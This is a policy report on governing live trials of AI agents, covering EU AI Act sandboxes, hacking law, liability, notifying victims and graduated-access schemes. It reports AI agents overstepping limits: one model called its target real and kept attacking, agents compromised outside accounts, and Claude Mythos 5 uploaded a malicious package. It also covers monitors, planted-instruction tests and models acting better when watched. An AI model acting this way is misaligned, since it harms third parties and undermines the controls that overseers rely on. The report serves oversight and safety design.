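In 2026, the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* summarises the new deadlines, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives the dates on which the testing provisions took effect:

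| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Wider real-world testing and access to regulatory sandboxes begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation, a year later than first planned |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws |

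The wider scope covers products such as cars, trains and aircraft. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds a separate article on real-world testing for these products. Industrial robots and other machinery will instead get their AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

A regulatory sandbox is a testing programme that an authority supervises, rather than an isolated computing environment. The EU's AI Office may also set one up for the whole Union, with priority for smaller companies. A company that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the AI Act, but it remains liable for damage to third parties.

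### Computer misuse law

Legislators wrote the laws against hacking with human intruders in mind. In the United Kingdom, the basic offence is making a computer perform a function in order to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. The main US law covers intentional access without authorisation. In both countries, recklessness about damage can make the offence more serious, but prosecutors still have to prove what the person knew or intended about the access.

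Organisers who honestly believed that a test was sealed would therefore have a strong defence, but it would be much weaker if they saw an agent attacking outsiders and let it continue. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real and carried on, but an AI model is not a legal person, and its reasoning does not show what its operators knew. The owner's permission removes the legal problem for the owner's own systems, as in the ARTEMIS trial at a university.

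Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, reported calls for tougher penalties and noted that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. If careless testing were a crime, organisers who never checked their barriers could be prosecuted. But companies could also be discouraged from searching old records for harm that nobody else has noticed. Anthropic found its incidents through a voluntary search, so a harsher law would need to treat prompt disclosure leniently.

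### Who answers for a shared trial

A victim who sues for negligence generally has to show that an organiser owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. They do not have to prove that anyone intended to break in, but courts often restrict claims for purely financial losses. New EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They will seldom help the victim of a pre-release test, because a maker can defend itself by showing that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

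Several organisations may share a trial, and each controls something that can fail:

| Organisation | What it usually controls | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its safeguards and often the prompt | Telling the model it is offline without checking |
| Outside tester | The test environment | Leaving a route to the internet open |
| Host | The computers or network on which the trial runs | Ignoring an alert about outgoing traffic |

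Either Anthropic or Irregular could have discovered the open connection in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to repair a system, because neither organisation waits for the other, but it does not settle who would have to pay.

How the law divides liability can change how much a victim recovers. Suppose a court finds the developer 60% responsible for a $90,000 loss and the tester 40%, and the tester has gone bankrupt. The victim can recover the full $90,000 from the developer if the law makes each responsible party liable for the whole loss, but only $54,000 if each owes just its own share. The developer and tester can agree by contract to split the cost differently, but this does not normally reduce what the victim can claim.

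US officials consider the division of responsibilities unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. That work should also cover outside testers. Until a rule is settled, organisations sharing a trial should agree in writing who stops it, who keeps the records, who notifies outsiders and who is first to pay them.

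### Telling people they were harmed

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By Friday it had identified the three incidents it reported that month, and on Monday it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. It had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic sent the first notices four days after starting the review, which is fairly quick, but the earliest incident dated from April, so the victims had gone up to three months with no warning to change stolen passwords.

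The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents, the party that caused the activity held the main evidence. A victim may therefore depend on the organisers to learn what an agent took. The firm also argues that the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves. That is too strong for Hugging Face, which found the intrusion and contacted the FBI before it knew whose agents were responsible.

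Some victims are harder to find than a company with a security team. According to Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI's continuing review found that its agents had also compromised four accounts on four publicly available services and had used one of them to relay traffic. Trial organisers may have to ask such a service to warn the affected customer. Download records might identify some of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package only by network address.

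Existing laws mostly make the victim responsible for reporting. Under EU data protection law, a company normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to a regulator after becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A planned US rule would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was not finalized in September and was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Neither deadline helps much if the victim has not noticed the intrusion.

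Some laws require developers to report incidents. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most advanced models to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The law's definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a copied database would probably not count. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Reports under both laws go to public authorities, which may or may not warn the people affected.

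The October 2026 guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA comes closer to what victims need. It recommends that organisations coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), the guidance is aimed especially at work with unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. That focus fits the tests that went wrong in the summer. The guidance also covers more than hacking. An agent that writes to strangers or spends money without authority can cause a control incident without breaching anyone's computer, and a data breach law would not apply in that case.

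Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance as a playbook that "leaves victims dangerously exposed". The criticism is fair in that an outsider cannot compel a company to follow voluntary advice. Contracts alone do not protect every outsider. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers, testing firms and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that spread to them, but a volunteer maintainer has no such agreement.

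Organisers can make up for some of this before a trial starts by setting up a log, which the agent cannot alter, of every outside address it contacts. They will then know whom to warn. A useful notice gives the times of the activity, the accounts and machines involved, and anything the agent copied, changed or left behind. If the agent obtained a password, the organisers should send a brief warning straight away and the full details later, since the owner can change the password without knowing how the agent got it.

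## Schemes that widen access in steps

Organisers often cannot ask permission from everyone an agent might affect, but they can limit how many people it can reach while they are still learning about it. Graduated access schemes do this by widening an agent's access in steps. They state what evidence is needed to widen access and what signs of trouble will narrow it. Researchers, companies and government agencies have published several such schemes, but most describe the steps in more detail than the track record an agent needs to move up a step.

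### The published schemes

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) divides business agents into five readiness levels. At the lowest level, the agent works only in a sandbox. At the next three, it may read approved information, then prepare actions for a person to approve, then carry out limited actions itself. At the highest, it may run whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring. In one illustrative case, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment, and the system holds it because company policy requires a second approval above $50,000.

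Assessors judge readiness by scoring an agent from 0 to 4 in 12 areas, such as authority and safe failure. The agent needs at least a 3 in the high-risk areas, where a 3 means software enforces the rule while the agent runs. These scores mostly describe the controls around an agent, so a company could do well on them without knowing how often its agent makes serious mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues separate an agent's authority from the evidence for it. Their evaluation ladder starts with fixed datasets, replayed incidents and a sandbox. Next comes shadow mode, in which the agent works on live problems but cannot change anything. The last step is a canary release, in which the agent takes reversible actions on a small part of the live service. Testers may claim only what the highest step they have tested can support. Zhao and colleagues would start with an action that is frequent, reversible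 and easy to check automatically.

A few schemes set numerical limits. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three release gates. The agent must first replay known incidents without repeating any serious failure. It then faces unusual and hostile situations in simulation, where the rate of catastrophic outcomes must stay below a limit such as 0.1%. The last gate is shadow mode or a small live release that software reverses after a violation. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a catastrophic outcome, far more than most small trials can manage.

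For physical systems, each of Singh and colleagues' stages removes one simplifying assumption. A delayed command that only corrupts data in a simulator can move a powered arm once testers connect the real hardware. Before connecting it, they should deliberately send late and outdated commands and check that the machine does not regain its authority by itself after a stop.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance give the most cautious advice. In May 2026, they told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to add access and autonomy in phases. They also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. They set no thresholds, so each organisation has to decide what counts as low-risk and how much evidence is enough.

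Some proposals pay more attention to how an agent loses access. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), each skill has its own level. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded decision by a person, while demotion is automatic when quality falls. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for programming agents, automatically demotes an agent when tests show that a model upgrade has made it worse.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, scores agents out of 100. An agent can enter the "trusted" tier, which starts at 71, only if its score stays at 76 or above for a set period. It loses its place when its score falls to the tier's floor. The five-point gap prevents an agent near the boundary from repeatedly moving between tiers.

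| Scheme | What changes at each step | Number required for promotion | How an agent loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Authority | Scores for controls, but no failure rate | No explicit rule |
| Zhao and colleagues | Realism of the test, then authority | No general threshold | It returns to shadow mode if unsupported actions increase or its data sources change |
| Qi and colleagues | Realism of the test | Catastrophic outcomes below a limit such as 0.1% | Automatic rollback after a violation |
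| Singh and colleagues | Realism of the equipment and surroundings | Depends on the claim | Interlocks and stops end an unsafe test |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Access and autonomy | None | Operators reduce both after failures |
| AWS | Tools and authority | A sustained score | Immediate demotion for a low safety score or a detected attack |

*The Agentic Trust Framework*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, names its levels after job grades, from Intern to Principal. The analogy is imperfect because a promoted employee is still the same person, while an upgrade can replace an agent's model overnight.

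### A six-level synthesis

The scheme below is a synthesis of these proposals and the lessons of earlier trials. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Level | Reach | Cap | Supervision | Evidence for entry | Triggers for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Simulated tools | Imitation systems with no route outside | Running time and computing budget | Automatic scoring, with people reading a sample | Tested barriers and a working way for the agent to give up | An attempt to leave the sandbox ends the trial |
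| 1. Real data, read-only | Selected records, with no way to send anything out | Records read per day | Daily review of the logs | Clean results on ordinary and hard cases in simulation | Trying to change data, or obeying an instruction hidden in it |
| 2. Drafted actions | The same records and a drafts folder | Drafts per day | A person checks each draft | Accurate reading and resistance to planted instructions | A draft that would have caused serious harm |
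| 3. Approved actions | Live systems and people who have agreed to take part | A small limit per action | A person approves each action | Enough clean drafts to meet the failure limit | A seriously harmful request, an attempt to avoid approval, or a careless approver |
| 4. Independent action within limits | Listed counterparties who have agreed to take part | Limits per action, per day and for the whole trial | Live watching, with a measured stopping time | Enough clean requests under approval | An out-of-scope action, a serious near miss, or a monitoring failure |
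| 5. Ordinary use | What the job requires | Higher limits, but still limits | Automated monitoring and regular audits | A clean record of independent action, and a named person who accepts the remaining risk | An incident, a rising error rate, or a change of model |

Before a trial starts, its organisers should write down the failure rate they will accept. If they choose the rate afterwards, they can adjust it to fit the result. Pistillo and Stix (2025), of Apollo Research, recommend this for US defence and intelligence agencies in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*. They concede that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming, in which a model hides its real goals or abilities. They would use the rate to identify clearly intolerable results.

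Organisers also need to agree on what counts as a promotion. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires evidence for any change that lets the agent take even one consequential action it could not take before. A new tool, a higher spending cap and a longer list of recipients would all qualify. Evidence does not count if it has expired or comes from an environment too different from the new one.

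Someone who does not depend on the product's launch should sign off on each promotion. Software should reduce the agent's access as soon as a trigger occurs, without waiting for a signature. The agent should drop to a level where the organisers can study the fault without putting anyone at risk, even if that level is several steps down. When a monitor flags something suspicious in a live trial, Pistillo and Stix suggest saving the session and running thousands of simulations from that point to see what the model might have done next.

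### Separate levels for money, messages, code and machines

An agent's success at buying the right paper is no evidence that it can run code safely, so each kind of action needs its own level of access. Zhao and colleagues likewise expect authority to grow through many narrow permissions rather than through one agent that may do anything.

| | Drafted actions (level 2) | Independent action within limits (level 4) | Example of a trigger for demotion |
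|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The agent fills a shopping basket but has no means of payment | It pays listed sellers with a capped card | It splits an order to get under the cap |
| Messages | It writes drafts | It writes to people who have agreed, with a daily cap for each | It makes a false claim or an unauthorised promise |
| Code | It proposes a program, which runs only on a sealed copy | It runs programs in an environment that staff can restore, using keys that do not permit deletion | It tries to open a new connection or change its own permissions |
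| Machines | It plans a movement and tests it in a simulator | It sends a few permitted commands, within speed and force limits built into the hardware | An interlock trips or a command arrives late |

Some actions should never be left to an agent alone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) reserves standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks whose results are easy to reverse. However good its record is, an agent might always need a person's approval to sign contracts, delete records that have no backup or move a heavy robotic arm near people.

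### An office purchasing agent

In this invented example, a company wants an agent to buy office supplies and email suppliers about them. The company makes about 15 purchases each working day. It defines a serious error as an order or promise that would cost more than $50 to undo, or a message that discloses confidential information. It will accept a serious error in at most 1% of purchases, so the agent needs about 300 purchases without one at the draft level and about 300 more at the approved-action level.

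| Level | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | For a week, it deals with imitation shops and mailboxes. It handles 300 ordinary purchases and 300 hard ones, such as an invoice with altered bank details. | No serious errors |
| 1 | For a week, it reads real orders and suppliers' emails, including 20 emails with malicious instructions that the organisers planted. | It obeys none of the 20 |
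| 2 | For four weeks, it drafts 300 orders and the emails that go with them. A clerk places the real orders. | No serious errors |
| 3 | For four weeks, it deals with six suppliers who have agreed to take part. The clerk approves each email and each order of up to $200. | No serious errors in 300 purchases. The clerk refuses 37 of 40 bad requests planted by the organisers. |
| 4 | It acts alone with the same suppliers. It may spend $200 per order, $1,000 a day and $5,000 in total, and send 20 emails a day. | Sixty clean purchases, then a serious error |

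The 20 planted emails are weak evidence, because even if the agent resists all of them, attackers could still succeed up to 14% of the time. The organisers therefore set the mail server to deliver only to the six suppliers, whatever the agent tries to send.

On the fifth day of independent work, a supplier offers a discount if the office takes a delivery of toner every month for a year. The agent accepts by email. Each delivery costs $180, so the first payment is within the card's limit, but the agent has committed the office to spending $2,160. The organisers had not limited the commitments it could make.

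The person watching notices the supplier's confirmation 20 minutes later and stops the agent. Nobody can unsend the email, but under the supplier's agreement to take part, no commitment above $200 binds the office without a manager's signature, so the office cancels the other 11 deliveries at no cost. With an ordinary supplier, it might have owed another $1,980.

Software returns the agent to drafting messages and to spending money only with approval. One error in 61 purchases puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 7.5%, far above the company's limit. The 300 error-free purchases made under approval had not revealed the problem, because no supplier had offered a long-term deal during those four weeks.

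The organisers then send the agent 50 different long-term offers in simulation, and it accepts nine. They instruct it to refer any deal involving future purchases to a person. They also make the mail server hold any message that does not follow a fixed order form, a safeguard that works even if the agent ignores the instruction. In a new set of 300 offers, the agent accepts none.

The agent spends another four weeks drafting messages and four more sending them with approval. About 20 weeks into the trial, it can again make purchases and send standard order forms on its own, but every other message still needs approval.

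### Objections to graduated access

An agent that behaves well at one level of access may not behave well at the next. Its drafts do not show how it would handle the replies, and it may behave better when it can tell that someone is reading its requests. The caps therefore matter more than the agent's record, because they limit the loss whatever the agent does. They should rise slowly. Doubling a $1,000 daily cap puts another $1,000 a day at risk, while raising it to $50,000 on the same evidence would put another $49,000 a day at risk.

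Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately, as the toner deal showed. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one low-risk tool gains all of the agent's permissions and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent.

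If organisers treat every new combination of tools as a promotion, they soon have too many to test, since ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Dividing the work between agents is more practical. One agent could read suppliers' emails and pass only a product, a quantity and a price to a second agent, which can pay but never sees the emails. Ordinary software should check those three values before any payment, since an attacker who controls the first agent could still alter them.

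Commercial pressure usually favours promoting an agent, because wider access saves staff time immediately, while the harm it risks may never happen. A manager who had promised savings within three months would have good reason to skip the purchasing agent's second round of drafts and approvals. A written failure limit and an independent signature make this harder, but the company can change its own rules. A public authority decides when to grant or withdraw a self-driving car company's permit, but most office agents have no such authority above them.

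Strict demotion rules also create pressure. Suppose a monitor checks each purchase once and raises a false alarm 0.4% of the time, the rate at which Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked ordinary actions. At 15 purchases a day, it would wrongly demote the agent about once every 17 working days. If each alarm meant eight more weeks of drafts and approvals, the agent would rarely work independently, and staff might switch the monitor off. An alarm should reduce access at once, but the count should restart only if a person confirms that the alarm was correct.

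People who approve an agent's requests can become less careful over time. In the example, the clerk might refuse all 20 bad requests planted in the first two weeks, but only 17 of 20 in the last two. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for agents that repair computer networks, in which patterns of human overrides trigger a review and possible demotion of the agent. An inattentive approver overrides fewer requests, which can make the agent look more reliable than it is. A second person should therefore examine a sample of the agent's requests, including those the first person approved.

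### Why dangerous-capability tests should not climb

Tests that measure dangerous capabilities with reduced safeguards should stay at level 0, in a sealed environment. An agent moves up a level by behaving well in the configuration that customers will use, whereas these tests use a configuration that will never go into ordinary use.

An agent's success in a hacking test is a reason to give it less access. Under a scheme that rewarded task success, GPT-6.2 Astra would move closer to live networks because it broke into AISI's hardest cyber range. That result is instead a reason for stronger barriers around the next test. Testing on a real network, with its owner's agreement, should be a separate decision with its own justification.

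The results still matter for the public version of the model. If a model can break into a well-protected network, the organisers need stronger evidence that their sandbox will hold before they let the public version run code, even with its filters on.

### Simulation only, or live trials early

A more cautious alternative is to replace live trials with simulation. OpenAI's replays of recorded conversations forecast many kinds of misbehaviour fairly well without exposing anyone to it. But testers cannot tell how accurate a simulator is without comparing it with reality, and OpenAI found its largest forecasting error only after it had released the model. Qi and colleagues call the mismatch between simulation and reality a core limitation. If a company skips live trials, its launch becomes the first live test, with more users and less supervision.

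Others would start small live trials early, because real people expose problems that nobody thought to simulate. Anthropic ran its browser pilot to find such problems. The argument works well when the damage depends on how much the agent does. An agent that can spend $20 a day with suppliers who have agreed to take part cannot do much harm, so its live trial could begin alongside the simulations.

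Keeping a trial small does not limit the harm, however, when the effects of a single action can spread, as they did after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package. The choice between the two views therefore depends on the worst harm the agent could cause in one action. If a cap can keep that harm small and the people affected have agreed to it, testers gain little by waiting for a better simulator. An agent that can run code and reach other people's systems rarely meets these conditions, so its testers should learn as much as they can in simulation first.
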